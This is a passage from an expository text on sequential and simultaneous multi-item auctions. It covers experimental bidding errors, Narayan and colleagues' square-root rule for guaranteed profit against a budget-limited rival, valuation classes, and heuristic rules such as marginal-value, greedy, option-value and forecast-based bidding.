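In 1993, McAfee and Vincent proposed risk aversion as an explanation for falling prices. The price of the last item is the hardest to predict, so a cautious bidder might pay extra to buy early. In Wang's sealed auctions, equilibrium prices would have varied almost twice as much for the third item as for the first. Risk aversion could explain high early bids, but not why other subjects skipped the first two items and waited for the third. It also can't explain first-price bids above value, since winning with such a bid guarantees a loss. Otamendi and colleagues conclude that only implausible levels of risk aversion could justify how their most aggressive subjects bid, although they lack the data to test the two explanations against each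 other.

### What the mistakes cost

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that people don't bother to avoid mistakes that cost them very little. This is true of some of the bids in Wang's experiment, because a bidder who skips the early items loses nothing on average if the rivals follow the equilibrium.

A bidder with a value of 50 who bids full value on the first item is certain to win it, because no rival following the equilibrium bids more than 50. They pay 40 on average and make 10, about 30% less than the 14.4 they would earn with the equilibrium bids. The same mistake costs nothing to a bidder with a value of 100, who would win the first item anyway.

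Small stakes may also explain some of the errors in Madrid. The winner of the first good in a first-price round made about 28 tokens, or seven euros, less than in equilibrium. But only one of the eight rounds counted for payment, so the average loss was less than a euro.

The car dealers had much more at stake. Cho and colleagues calculate that a bidding program based on their model, but never distracted, would have earned more by bidding lower than the dealers did. If every bidder had used it, nobody would have bid early, and dealers' profits would have been almost four times as high. Cho and colleagues inferred the dealers' values from the bids, so these figures depend on the model being right.

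### Mistakes a bidder can exploit

The most consistent error is overbidding on early items, and you can profit from it by waiting. Suppose that in Wang's setting all four rivals bid their full value on every item, and that your value is 100. If you also bid your full value, you win the first item at 80 on average and make 20. If you bid the equilibrium amounts, you make about 50, because you sometimes win one of the first two items at too high a price. If you wait for the third item, you pay 40 on average and make 60.

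Waiting works less well if others do it too. If all four rivals skip the first item, the remaining bidder can get it for nothing. Wang's groups contained both bidders who waited and bidders who didn't, and in the sealed format the third item sold for only six less than the first. A bidder facing strangers doesn't know in advance how many of them will wait.

In the Madrid experiment, matching rivals' high bids was also a mistake. In first-price rounds, the line fitted to bids on the third good ran from about 29 to 84. Against a rival who bids on that line, the best bid is about half the bidder's value plus 14.5, almost the same as the equilibrium bid. It earns 5.7 on average, while the subjects who reached the third good averaged only 0.9, including those who lost.

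Exploiting a rival's budget takes more knowledge. In Bergmann and Konovalov's sales, the strongest bidder had to know the rival's budget and stay in the bidding long enough to use it up. Few bidders outside a laboratory know a rival's budget exactly, and the subjects who did know it often stopped bidding at the wrong price.

In the Korean auctions, a patient dealer can use low early bids to learn how high the others have bid and avoid overpaying, but only if some of the others bid early. Cho and colleagues find that if every dealer bid rationally and paid full attention, there would be nothing to learn before the last second.

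A bidder who waits has to wait until enough rivals have left. In Madrid, the bidding did not come down when one overbidder left after the first good. Winners of the second good in second-price rounds made 10.3, slightly less than winners of the first. Profits rose, to 23.8, only after half the group had left. One of the two remaining bidders still got nothing, so reaching the last round was worth about 12 on average. Subjects in earlier second-price rounds should therefore have bid about 12 less than their value, but most bid far more.

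## A bidding rule that guarantees a profit

A bidder can't learn from experiments which mistakes a particular group of rivals will make. Narayan and colleagues propose that it instead look for what they call its risk-free profit, the largest profit it can be certain of making whatever its rivals do.

The bidder cannot be certain of a profit if its rivals have unlimited money, because they could outbid it on every item. The proposal therefore assumes a limit on what all the rivals together can spend. Let B be this limit, with amounts scaled so that the whole set of items is worth 1 to the bidder. If the items are worth 100 to the bidder and the rivals can spend 25, then B is 0.25. The bidder knows its own valuation and B, but not how many rivals there are or what they want.

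For a single item, the bidder bids B, or a cent more if it would lose a tie, and nobody can afford to beat that. Its risk-free profit is 1 − B.

### Why one hostile rival is the worst case

Suppose several rivals have 25 to spend between them. A single rival with 25 could copy them by placing the highest of their bids in each round. It could also pay 20 for one item, which two rivals with 12.5 each couldn't do. A profit guaranteed against one rival with all the money is therefore guaranteed against any group that shares the same total, even if its members collude. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated auctions in which players bid from virtual budgets. Its proof uses a single adversary that simulates the other players privately and bids as they would have.

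The worst rival also aims only to reduce the bidder's profit. Narayan and colleagues model the sale as a zero-sum game, in which the rival loses whatever the bidder gains. The rival knows the bidder's valuation and gets no value from the items or from unspent money. This is one of the auctions with externalities described earlier, because one of the two bidders buys items only to keep them from the other.

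Narayan (2022), in *Multi-Item Auctions and Fair Division*, gives a real case of paying for something without wanting it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a large nuclear arsenal. Russia and the United States had no direct use for the weapons but paid Ukraine to dismantle them because they feared the weapons would spread.

### Dividing the total value among the items

The bidding rule needs a price for each item. The prices must add up to the bidder's value for the full set of items, and every smaller set must be worth at least the sum of its items' prices. The bidder can then add up the prices of the items it wins without overestimating what they are worth.

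For an additive valuation, the prices are the values of the items. For a submodular valuation, the bidder can list the items in any order and price each one at the value it adds to the items before it. The bidder in the earlier example, who valued A at 5, B at 3 and the pair at 7, can price A at 5 and B at 2. If it wins only B, it gets a value of 3, which is more than the price of 2.

Suitable prices also exist for a wider class, the fractionally subadditive or XOS valuations. A valuation is XOS if it can be described by a list of additive valuations, where the value of any set is the highest total that any valuation on the list gives it. For example, suppose a dealer with one stand at a fair can show either furniture or pictures. Two chairs are worth 3 each on a furniture stand, and a painting is worth 4 on a picture stand. With the items ordered as chair, chair, painting, the two additive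 valuations are (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 4), and the dealer's value for a set of items is the larger of the two totals.

This valuation isn't submodular. If the dealer has only the painting, a chair adds nothing, but if the dealer already has the painting and one chair, the second chair adds 2. All three items together are worth 6, and the furniture valuation gives that total, so the prices are 3 for each chair and 0 for the painting.

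A valuation is subadditive, or complement-free, if two sets are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values:

v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T)

This excludes the matching candlesticks, but it allows every XOS valuation and some others. For example, suppose a bidder values any one or two of three identical items at 6 in total, and all three at 12. This valuation is subadditive, because 12 is no more than 6 + 6. But if three prices add up to 12, the two highest add up to at least 8, which is more than the 6 that two items are worth. So no suitable prices exist, and the valuation is not XOS.

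### The square-root rule

Suppose the bidder has an XOS valuation and suitable prices that add up to 1. It bids the same fraction c of each item's price, whatever happens during the sale.

To win an item, the rival has to pay at least the bidder's bid. If the prices of the items the rival wins add up to s, the rival has spent at least c × s. It can't spend more than B, so s is at most B/c. The bidder therefore wins items whose prices add up to at least 1 − B/c. It pays the fraction c of those prices, and the items are worth at least the prices, so its profit is at least

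(1 − c)(1 − B/c) = 1 + B − c − B/c

A higher c wins more items but leaves less profit on each. The expression is largest when c² = B, so the best fraction is c = √B, and the guarantee is

1 + B − 2√B = (1 − √B)²

The same bids give the same guarantee under second-price rules, because the rival still must pay at least the bidder's bid to win an item, and the bidder never pays more than its own bid.

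Suppose three items are worth 50, 30 and 20 to an additive bidder, and the rivals can spend 25, which is 0.25 of the total value. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the bidder bids half of each item's value, or 25, 15 and 10. The table shows every set of items the rivals can afford if ties go to them.

| Items the rivals buy | Rivals' spending | Value of the bidder's items | Bidder pays | Bidder's profit |
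|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The item worth 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| The item worth 30 | 15 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| The item worth 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| The items worth 30 and 20 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The bidder earns at least 25 whichever items the rivals buy and whatever the order of sale, even if it announces its bids in advance. Calculating the bids takes one multiplication per item, whereas backward induction can require billions of states for 20 distinct items.

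The guarantee is only a lower limit. If the bidder adds a cent to each bid, the rivals can no longer afford either of the last two choices in the table, and the guarantee rises to almost 35. That improvement depends on knowing almost to the cent how much the rivals can spend. If they have 25.02 instead of 25, the guarantee drops back to about 25.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

The bidder has to estimate B, and the guarantee depends smoothly on the estimate. A bidder who bids a fraction c when the true limit is B loses (c − √B)²/c of the best guarantee the rule can give.

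| Assumed B | True B | Fraction bid | Guarantee | Guarantee with the right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |

A moderate mistake in estimating B, in either direction, lowers the guaranteed profit by about 0.02 of the total value. In the earlier sale of items A, B and C, by contrast, an error of two cents in one estimate reduced bidder 3's profit from 8 to 1. But a large underestimate of B can remove the guarantee completely, because rivals whose money reaches the fraction c can buy everything at the bidder's prices. A bidder who thinks that B is between 0.25 and 0.36 should therefore set c to 0.6, which guarantees at least 0.16 throughout that range.

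### Two items, and why both sides may want to lose

With only a few items, a bidder can do better than the square-root rule by adjusting its bids as the auctions proceed. Suppose that two items are worth 50 each to the bidder and the rival has 36, so B is 0.36. Under the square-root rule, the bidder bids 30 on each item. The rival can afford to win only one item at that price, so the rule guarantees the bidder a profit of 20.

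Consider a bidder who chooses its second bid after seeing the first result. If the rival has bought the first item, the bidder bids whatever money the rival has left. If the rival hasn't, the bidder has to bid 36 to be sure of the second item, and makes 14 on it. The total profit then depends on the first bid:

| First bid | Profit if the rival buys the first item | Profit if the rival lets it go |
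|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 − 21 = 29 | 35 + 14 = 49 |
| 25 | 50 − 11 = 39 | 25 + 14 = 39 |
| 35 | 50 − 1 = 49 | 15 + 14 = 29 |

A first bid of 25 guarantees a profit of 39, or 0.39 of the total value, almost twice what the square-root rule guarantees. The best fixed fraction, slightly more than 0.36, guarantees only 32.

Both sides may want to lose the first item. If the bidder has bid 35, it would rather lose, because the rival would then have only 1 left for the second item. The rival would also rather lose, because the bidder would then pay 35 for an item worth 50 and the rival would still have 36 for the second item. Narayan and colleagues point out that the rival does best by losing early items at high prices. This is a more extreme version of the budget strategy in the Ohio State experiment.

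### Why no rule does better when there are many items

For longer sales of equal items, Narayan and colleagues work backwards. Let F(m, b) be the bidder's risk-free profit when m items worth 1 each remain and the rival has b left. Suppose that the rival bids a on the next item. The bidder can take it, for a total of 1 − a + F(m − 1, b), or leave it, for F(m − 1, b − a). The rival chooses a so that the better of these two options is as bad as possible for the bidder:

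F(m, b) = min over a of max[1 − a + F(m − 1, b), F(m − 1, b − a)]

With three items and B = 0.36, the rival has 1.08. It bids 0.52 on the first item. If the bidder takes the item, it makes 0.48 now and can be sure of another 0.46, for a total of 0.94. If the bidder leaves it, the rival has only 0.56 left and the bidder can again be sure of 0.94, which is 0.31 of the total value of 3.

| Number of equal items | Risk-free profit at B = 0.36, as a share of total value |
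|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.28 |
| Very many | 0.16 |

The last figure is the guarantee of the square-root rule. The numbers fall towards it because the rival can also use square-root bids. Suppose 100 items worth 1 each remain and the rival has 25, so the guarantee is (√100 − √25)² = 25. The rival bids 0.5 on the next item. If the bidder takes the item, it makes 0.5, and the guarantee on the other 99 items is (√99 − √25)² = 24.50. If it leaves the item, the rival pays 0.5 and has 24.5 left, and the guarantee on the rest is (√99 − √24.5)² = 25.00. The total is 25.00 either way. If the rival always bids √(its remaining money / the number of remaining items), the bidder gains almost nothing by choosing which items to take.

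Narayan and colleagues prove by induction that the risk-free profit in a sale of m equal items is at most (1 − √B)² + 1/√m. No rule can therefore guarantee more than the square-root rule does by over 0.1 with 100 items, or by over 0.01 with 10,000. The limit holds even if the rival announces its strategy in advance and the bidder randomizes. The researchers find it surprising that a rule that ignores everything that happens in the sale does as well as any rule that reacts. The proof uses only equal items with additive values. Additive values are also submodular and XOS, so no rule can guarantee a higher share to all submodular or all XOS bidders either.

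At the extremes, the exact answer for equal items is simple. Suppose that there are ten items worth 10 each.

- If the rival has only 0.5, the bidder should bid 0.5 on every item. It wins them all and makes 95, while the square-root rule guarantees 86.
- If the rival has 95, the bidder should bid 9.5 on every item. It is sure to win one, for a profit of 0.5, while the square-root rule guarantees 0.06.

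Between the extremes the exact formula quickly becomes complicated. It already has six different cases for three items when B is below 1.

A simpler way to react is to reapply the square-root rule after each sale, using the remaining items and the money the rivals have left. With additive values, this never lowers the guarantee. In the sale of items worth 50, 30 and 20, the first bid is still 25. If the rivals buy the first item at that price, they have no money left and the bidder gets the other two for free, for a profit of 50. If the bidder wins it, they have made 25 and are guaranteed at least another (√50 − √25)² ≈ 4.3. The guarantee therefore rises from 25 to 29.3.

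### Selling everything at once

The rival is weaker if the seller auctions all the items at the same time, in separate sealed-bid auctions. Narayan and colleagues assume that the rival's bids then can't add up to more than B, since it might win every item it bids on. In a sequential auction, a losing bid costs nothing, so the rival can bid the same money against the bidder on later items.

Suppose a bidder bids its full values for the same three items, worth 50, 30 and 20, in second-price auctions. If the items are sold one at a time, a rival with a budget of 25 can bid 25 on the first, 25 on the second and just under 20 on the third. The rival loses all three, so it spends nothing, but the bidder pays almost 70. If the items are sold simultaneously, the rival's bids can add at most 25 to the bidder's total payment, so the bidder's profit is at least 75.

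Bidding the full price of every item in a simultaneous second-price sale guarantees a profit of 1 − B, and no rule can guarantee more. On each item the bidder wins, it gains the item's price minus the rival's bid. On each item it loses, it gains zero, which is at least the price minus the rival's bid because the rival has bid at least the price. The total profit is therefore at least the sum of all the prices minus the sum of all the rival's bids, or 1 − B.

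Under first-price rules, the bidder has to randomize to benefit from a simultaneous sale. If its bids are predictable, the rival buys the items with the lowest bids until its money runs out, and with many equal items the profit again falls to about (1 − √B)². Instead, for each item the bidder can draw a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and bid x times the item's price. If the rival bids a fraction y of the price, the bidder wins when x is above y, and its expected profit, as a share of the price, is

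∫ (1 − x) dx, with x running from y to 1, which equals (1 − y)²/2

The rival reduces the bidder's profit most by bidding the same fraction on every item, and that fraction can be at most B. The bidder's expected profit is therefore at least (1 − B)²/2. An unlucky draw can bring in less, but the bidder never makes a loss because it never bids more than the price.

| B | Sequential sale, many items | Simultaneous, second-price | Simultaneous, first-price, random bids | Upper limit for first-price |
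|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The square-root rule also works in simultaneous first-price sales, and its guarantee is higher than that of the random rule when B is below about 0.17. (The paper's summary table gives a guarantee of 1 − B² for this range, which must be a misprint, since the paper also proves that nobody can guarantee more than 1 − 2B there.)

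The upper limits come from a rival who also randomizes. When B is 0.36, the rival picks half of the items at random and bids 57% of the price on those and 15% on the rest. The bidder can pay 57% for everything or 15% for half of the items, and makes a profit of 0.43 either way. The best guarantee for simultaneous first-price sales lies between the last two columns or, when B is small, between the square-root guarantee and the last column.

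Neither simultaneous rule uses B, the rivals' limit. The bidder needs B only to calculate how much profit it can be sure of, so a wrong estimate of B doesn't affect its bids.

Random bids also help in some repeated auctions. In the setting of *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), a bidder has its own budget and wants the item in only some rounds. If it always bids at least twice the average amount of money per round, it can afford at most half of the wins it wants. If it always bids less, an adversary can block it in about half of the rounds. A fixed bid therefore can't guarantee more than half of the ideal result, but a random bid can, because the adversary doesn't know how much it has to bid to block the bidder.

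### Subadditive valuations

The square-root rule relies on suitable prices, which a subadditive valuation may not have. Narayan and colleagues solve the case of identical items with a different rule, in which the bidder chooses a target number q, bids the same amount on every item, and stops after winning q of them.

To keep the bidder below q items, the rival would have to buy m − q + 1 of the m items. If the rival has to pay slightly more than B/(m − q + 1) for each, it can't afford that many, so the bidder wins at least q. Subadditivity then gives a minimum value for the items the bidder has won. Half of the items must be worth at least half of the total, because two such halves make up the whole set. Similarly, a third of the items must be worth at least a third of the total, and so on.

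Suppose 100 identical items are worth 100 in total and the rivals can spend 20. The bidder aims for 50 items and bids 20/51, or about 0.39, on each. It pays about 19.6 for items worth at least 50, so its profit is at least 30.4.

| B | Best target | Guarantee with many items |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Half of the items | 1/2 − B |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | A third | 1/3 − B/2 |
| 1/2 to 3/5 | A quarter | 1/4 − B/3 |

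These guarantees are at most (1 − √B)², and equal it only when B is 1/4, 4/9, 9/16 and so on. The difference is small for most values of B, but large when the rivals have very little money. If B is 0.04, the constant-bid rule guarantees 0.46, while an XOS bidder is guaranteed 0.64.

This loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are 102 identical items and the rival has a budget of 4. The first item the bidder wins is worth 42, each of the next 100 adds 0.16, and the last adds another 42. The rival only has to stop the bidder from completing the set, so if the bidder wins the first item, the rival bids 0.58 on each later one until it wins an item. A bidder who beats all of those bids pays about 58, which is as much as the later items add, including the 42 for completing the set. Once the rival has one item, the rest is an additive sale of items worth about 16 in total against a rival with about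 4 left. The bidder can be sure of about 4 more from that sale, for a total profit of about 46.

Narayan and colleagues prove that the constant-bid rule is the best possible for many items when B is below 1/4, and they conjecture that the same holds for every B below 1.

For distinct items with subadditive valuations, they give no rule for sequential sales. The nearest substitute for suitable prices may overstate the value of some sets by a factor of about ln m, where m is the number of items. Dividing the prices by that factor makes them safe, but they add up to only about 1/ln m of the value of all the items. In the earlier example with values of 6, 6 and 12, the highest safe prices are 3 each, for a total of 9 instead of 12.

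The bidder can still apply the square-root rule to safe prices, but the guarantee is small. With 1,000 items the factor is about 7. If B is 0.01, the guarantee is then about (√(1/7) − √0.01)², or 0.08, compared with 0.81 for an XOS bidder. If the rivals can spend more than a seventh of the total value, the guarantee is zero.

The same obstacle arises in other problems. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) uses safe prices to divide items among people, which weakens its result by a logarithmic factor. According to *q-Partitioning Valuations* (2023), a seller who posts prices in advance can secure half of the best possible welfare if all the buyers have XOS valuations, but the same method provably can't secure any constant fraction if their valuations are subadditive. The paper defines a series of classes between XOS and subadditive valuations to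 study where such results begin to fail.

In simultaneous sales, subadditive bidders can get a guarantee in another way. In *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012), a bidder who knows the distribution of the rivals' bids, but not the bids themselves, draws its own bids at random from the same distribution. The bidder and the rivals are then equally likely to win any given set of items. Because the bidder's valuation is subadditive, its values for the two sets add up to at least its value for all the items. The bidder therefore expects at least half of the total value and pays at most B on average, so its expected profit is at least 1/2 − B.

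This implies a guarantee for a bidder who doesn't know the distribution. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, if the bidder has a good reply to every random strategy of the rival, then it has one random strategy that does at least as well against all of them. So when bids are in whole cents, some random strategy guarantees 1/2 − B, less at most a cent or so per item. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this strategy. The argument also doesn't apply to sequential sales, where the rival's later bids can depend on what the bidder has already won.

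### Planning for an unlikely rival

The guarantee holds against any rival, because none can leave the bidder with less than a hostile one would. Few people bid only to hurt somebody else, but some ordinary rivals have reasons to be hostile. Narayan and colleagues mention sports teams that sign a star to keep the player from another team. *Budget Constraints in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* describes a different format, in which bidders bid on packages of items and might bid more than their own budgets to raise their rivals' costs.

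The rule can give up profit when the rivals are not hostile. Suppose that 100 items are worth 1 each to the bidder and 0.25 each to one additive rival, so that B is 0.25. If the bidder knew the rival's values, it could buy everything at 0.25 and make 75. Under the square-root rule, it bids 0.5 and makes 50 in first-price rounds. In second-price rounds, it pays only 0.25 and makes the full 75.

Under first-price rules, reapplying the rule after each sale does worse against this rival than keeping the rule fixed. The rival never wins, so it always has 25 left, and the bidder's bids rise as the remaining value shrinks. After 75 items the bidder bids the full value, and it makes only about 25 in total, no more than the guarantee. The two rules guarantee almost the same amount in a sale this long, but the fixed rule does better against rivals who keep losing.

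In a small sale, a bidder can give up less profit in return for a guarantee. In the earlier sale with equilibrium prices of 5 and 3, bidder 1 valued a first item at 10 and a second at 8. Suppose bidder 1 doesn't know that bidder 2's values are 6 and 3, only that bidder 2 won't spend more than 9 in total. If bidder 1 bids 4.5 on the first item and wins, it makes 5.5. If it loses, bidder 2 has at most 4.5 left, so bidder 1 can buy the second item for that amount and again make 5.5. With perfect information and a rival who plays the equilibrium, it would make 7.

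The rule's most serious limitation is that it needs a spending limit below the bidder's own total value. Narayan and colleagues suggest setting the limit by adding up what all the items are worth to each rival. But if just one rival values the items as highly as the bidder does, B is 1 and the guarantee is zero. The rule would also guarantee bidder 1 nothing in the earlier sale used to show that equilibria are NP-hard to compute, because its items were worth at most 11 to it and the small bidders' values added up to 21. Yet bidder 1 made 5.5 in equilibrium.

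The total can also leave out useful information. Suppose 100 items are worth 1 each to the bidder, and 250 rivals each want one item and value it at 0.5. Together the rivals could spend 125, so the guarantee is again zero. But if no rival bids above 0.5, the bidder can win every item by bidding slightly more than that, and make a profit of almost 50.

Limits based on values also assume that rivals don't overbid, but some subjects in the Madrid experiment did. A limit based on budgets is safer. In a fantasy basketball draft, for example, everyone knows how much each participant can spend. But the bidder has a fixed budget there too, and leftover money may be worth nothing, so profit is the wrong measure. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) guarantees such a bidder a share of the wins instead.

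## Other simple bidding rules

The square-root rule guarantees nothing when the rivals can spend as much as all the items are worth to the bidder. A bidder in that position, or one who can't estimate how much the rivals can spend, can use other rules. Some require only the bidder's own valuation, while others require a forecast of prices. Most guarantee something weaker than a sure profit.

### Bidding the marginal value

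The simplest rule for second-price rounds is to bid each item's marginal value given what you have already won, which requires knowing only your own valuation. You can't make a loss, because each price is at most the item's marginal value, and the marginal values of the items you win add up to the value of the whole set.

If every bidder follows this rule, each item goes to whoever values it most at that moment. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, prove that this way of assigning items achieves at least half of the maximum welfare when valuations are submodular. Finding the best allocation for such valuations is NP-hard.

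The proof is short. Let pⱼ be the winner's marginal value for item j, so that welfare is the sum of all the pⱼ. Suppose bidder i wins the set Aᵢ, but the best allocation would give it Oᵢ. Adding a missing item j to Aᵢ gains bidder i no more than j would have gained it when j was on sale, because it held fewer items then. That earlier gain was at most pⱼ, since bidder i lost. Therefore

vᵢ(Oᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(Aᵢ) + the sum of pⱼ over the items in Oᵢ

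Adding this up over all bidders shows that the best welfare is at most twice the actual welfare.

The loss can be almost that large. Suppose the seller offers A and then B. Bidder 1 wants one item and values either at 10, and bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 9.90. If both bid their marginal values, bidder 1 wins A at 9.90, and nobody wants B. Welfare is 10 instead of 19.90, and bidder 1 makes 0.10. If bidder 1 had let A go, it would have won B for nothing and made 10.

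Looking ahead doesn't always improve welfare. In an example from Ahunbay and colleagues, bidder 1 values a first item at 10 and a second at 9, while bidder 2 values them at 8 and 5.

| | Bidder 1 bids marginal value | Bidder 1 bids 6 on the first item |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Bidder 1, at 8 | Bidder 2, at 6 |
| Second item | Bidder 1, at 8 | Bidder 1, at 5 |
| Bidder 1's profit | 3 | 5 |
| Seller's revenue | 16 | 11 |
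| Welfare | 19 | 18 |

Bidding the marginal value gives the highest welfare here, but bidder 1 earns 2 more by deliberately losing the first item. A bidder loses nothing by following this rule on the last item, or when all bidders have additive valuations and no budget limits, since each item is then a separate auction.

Short-sighted bidding also preserves some welfare in simultaneous second-price auctions. Dütting and Kesselheim (2018), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, let bidders take turns revising their bids, each aiming for the set it likes best at current prices. If valuations are XOS and bidders revise their bids in a suitable way, welfare is at least a third of the best possible once everyone has had a turn, even if the bids never settle.

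### Choosing how many items to aim for

With two bidders and identical items, bidder 1 can use the greedy plan described earlier, letting the rival take the first items and then outbidding it on the rest. Against a rival with values of 8 and 5, aiming for two items earns 19 − 16 = 3 and aiming for one earns 10 − 5 = 5, so bidder 1 should aim for one.

Bidder 1 turns the plan into a bid using the earlier formula for equilibrium bids, but with greedy profits instead of equilibrium profits. If it wins the first item, it could make 9 − 8 = 1 on the second, and if it loses, it could make 5. Its bid is 10 + 1 − 5 = 6, the same as in equilibrium.

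Ahunbay and colleagues prove that greedy bidding gives the equilibrium prices and profits whenever at most one of the two bidders could profit from waiting. Their proof assumes that marginal values never rise and that nobody bids above marginal value. If both could profit from waiting and both bid greedily, one of them earns exactly its greedy profit and each wins at least as many items as it aimed for. They also cite Rodriguez's earlier study of equilibria between identical buyers who already hold some items.

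The greedy plan can fail if the rival overbids. Suppose three items are each worth 100 to bidder 1, and bidder 2 values a first at 65, a second at 53 and a third at nothing. The plan is to buy all three at 65 each, for a profit of 105. But if bidder 2 may overbid, it bids 71 for the first item in equilibrium, because winning it lets bidder 2 make 6 on the second. Bidder 1 would then pay 71 + 65 + 65 for all three and make only 99, so it waits for the third item and makes 100.

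A cautious version of the plan works against any number of rivals, provided their marginal values never rise and they never bid above those values. Let R(i) be the i-th highest of all the rivals' marginal values. If t items remain and you bid just above R(t − k + 1) in every round, the rivals can win at most t − k items, so you are sure to win at least k.

Suppose a third bidder, who wants one item and values it at 6, joins the sale in which bidder 2's values are 8 and 5. The rivals' combined list of values is then 8, 6, 5. Bidder 1 can be sure of getting one item at a price of about 6, for a profit of 4, or both at about 8 each, for a profit of 3. The plan also secures the profit of almost 50 in the earlier sale with 250 rivals, where the spending limit guaranteed nothing. But a bidder who uses it has to know how the rivals' values are distributed, not just their total, and has to trust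 the rivals not to overbid.

### Subtracting the profit from waiting

A bidder who wants only one item can subtract the profit it expects from waiting. The result is its option value:

option value = value of the item now − expected profit from the later rounds after losing this one

In the sale with values of 10, 8 and 3, bidder 1 could make a profit of 7 by waiting for the second item, so its option value for the first is 10 − 7 = 3.

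The calculation is circular when rivals differ, because the profit from waiting depends on who wins the current item, which depends on everybody's bids. Ban and Lavi get around this by guessing the highest and second-highest bidders, calculating all the option values from that guess, and checking whether those two do bid the most. They prove that a set of guesses that passes this test in every subgame gives a subgame perfect equilibrium of the second-price sale.

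More than one guess can pass. In one example, three bidders each want one item, and their values change from round to round. Bidder 1 values the three items at 8, 6 and 0; bidder 2 at 6, 5 and 0; and bidder 3 at 7, 3 and 2.

| Guess for the first item | First bids of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Profits of bidders 1, 2 and 3 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 wins | 7, 2 and 5 | 3, 4 and 2 | 15 |
| Bidder 2 wins | 3, 6 and 5 | 5, 1 and 2 | 14 |

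Bidders 1 and 2 would each rather the other won the first item, so a bidder who uses option values has to know which of the two equilibria the others expect. In another example, with four bidders and three items, no guess about who wins is consistent with everyone bidding their option values. That sale still has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but one bidder in it bids 8 when its option value is 10.

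Ban and Lavi also give a condition under which option-value bidding is an equilibrium with the best possible welfare. Roughly, the ranking of bidders by how much value they lose from one round to the next must stay the same throughout the sale. This is true if values stay constant, if they all shrink at the same rate, or if there are only two rounds. In the first two cases, there is only one option-value equilibrium, apart from ties.

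When values are private, a bidder might bid its value minus its average profit from waiting. This can be a mistake if the current price helps predict the next one. Suppose you want one item and value it at 10 in either of two second-price rounds. The prices are equally likely to be 4 now and 3 later, or 7 now and 9 later. Waiting earns 7 or 1, an average of 4, so the rule gives a bid of 6. That bid wins now at 4 but loses at 7, leaving you to buy later at 9, for an average profit of 3.5. Bidding 10 wins now at either price and averages 4.5.

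| First bid | You pay if prices are 4, then 3 | You pay if prices are 7, then 9 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Above 7 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |

A bid of 6 does worst because it wins only when waiting would have been cheaper. Ban and Lavi show that, in a two-round sale, the right first bid depends on the cases in which the bid wins. For each of those cases, the bidder subtracts the price from the option value and multiplies by the probability, then chooses the bid with the highest total. A bidder can use the simple average only when the current price gives no information about the profit from waiting.

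### Bidding against a price forecast

A bidder can forecast the highest rival bid in each round, without working out the rivals' strategies, and bid as if its own actions won't change that forecast. The problem then has only one decision-maker, so dynamic programming can solve it from the last item backwards. Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata proposed a method of this kind in 1999 for bidders who need particular combinations of items.

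Let E(S, t) be the most a bidder holding the set S can expect to end with when item t comes up, counting the value of its final holdings minus the payments still to come. In a second-price round, winning item t is worth

d = E(S with item t, t + 1) − E(S, t + 1)

and the bidder bids d. If p is the highest rival bid, then

E(S, t) = E(S, t + 1) + the average of max(d − p, 0)

In a first-price round, the bidder instead chooses the bid b that maximizes (d − b) times the probability of winning.

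This method can handle items that are worth more together. In the earlier candlestick example, A was worth 5 alone, B was worth 3 alone and the pair was worth 10. Suppose the bidder forecasts that B will cost 2 or 4 with equal probability. If it wins A, then B adds 5 in value, so it buys B at either price for an average profit of 2 and expects to end with 7, before subtracting the price of A. If it loses A, it buys B only at a price of 2 and expects to end with 0.5. It therefore bids the difference, 6.5, for A, which is more than A is worth alone. If B then costs 8, the bidder won't buy it and may have paid more for A than A is worth alone.

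The calculation covers only one bidder's holdings. For 20 distinct items, there are about a million possible sets, compared with billions of states in a full equilibrium calculation with three bidders.

This rule can fail because it assumes that the bidder's own wins don't affect later prices. Suppose again that bidder 1 has values of 10 and 9, and bidder 2 has values of 8 and 5. In past sales bidder 2 has bid 8 on the first item, won it, and then bid 5 on the second, so a forecast of 8 and then 5 matches past bids. Under this forecast, winning the first item is worth 10 + (9 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 9 to bidder 1, so it buys the item at 8 and expects a total profit of 6. But bidder 2 still has no item, so it bids 8 again. Bidder 1 makes a profit of only 3, when it could have made 5 by waiting for the second item as before.

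Bidder 1 could avoid the mistake by basing its forecast on who has won so far. It would forecast a next price of 8 after a win and 5 after a loss, which gives the correct bid of 6. In a larger sale, a bidder would need a separate forecast for each set of past winners, and would have seen few of those sets before.

Wellman, Greenwald and others later looked for self-confirming price forecasts, which match the resulting prices when every bidder optimizes against them. Such a forecast can still be wrong if rivals don't use it.

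### Limiting the regret

A bidder who has neither a forecast nor a spending limit can try to avoid large regrets. In *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kasberger and Schlag (2022) define a bid's loss in a single first-price auction as how much less expected profit it earns than the best bid against the same rivals. They look for the bid whose largest possible loss is smallest.

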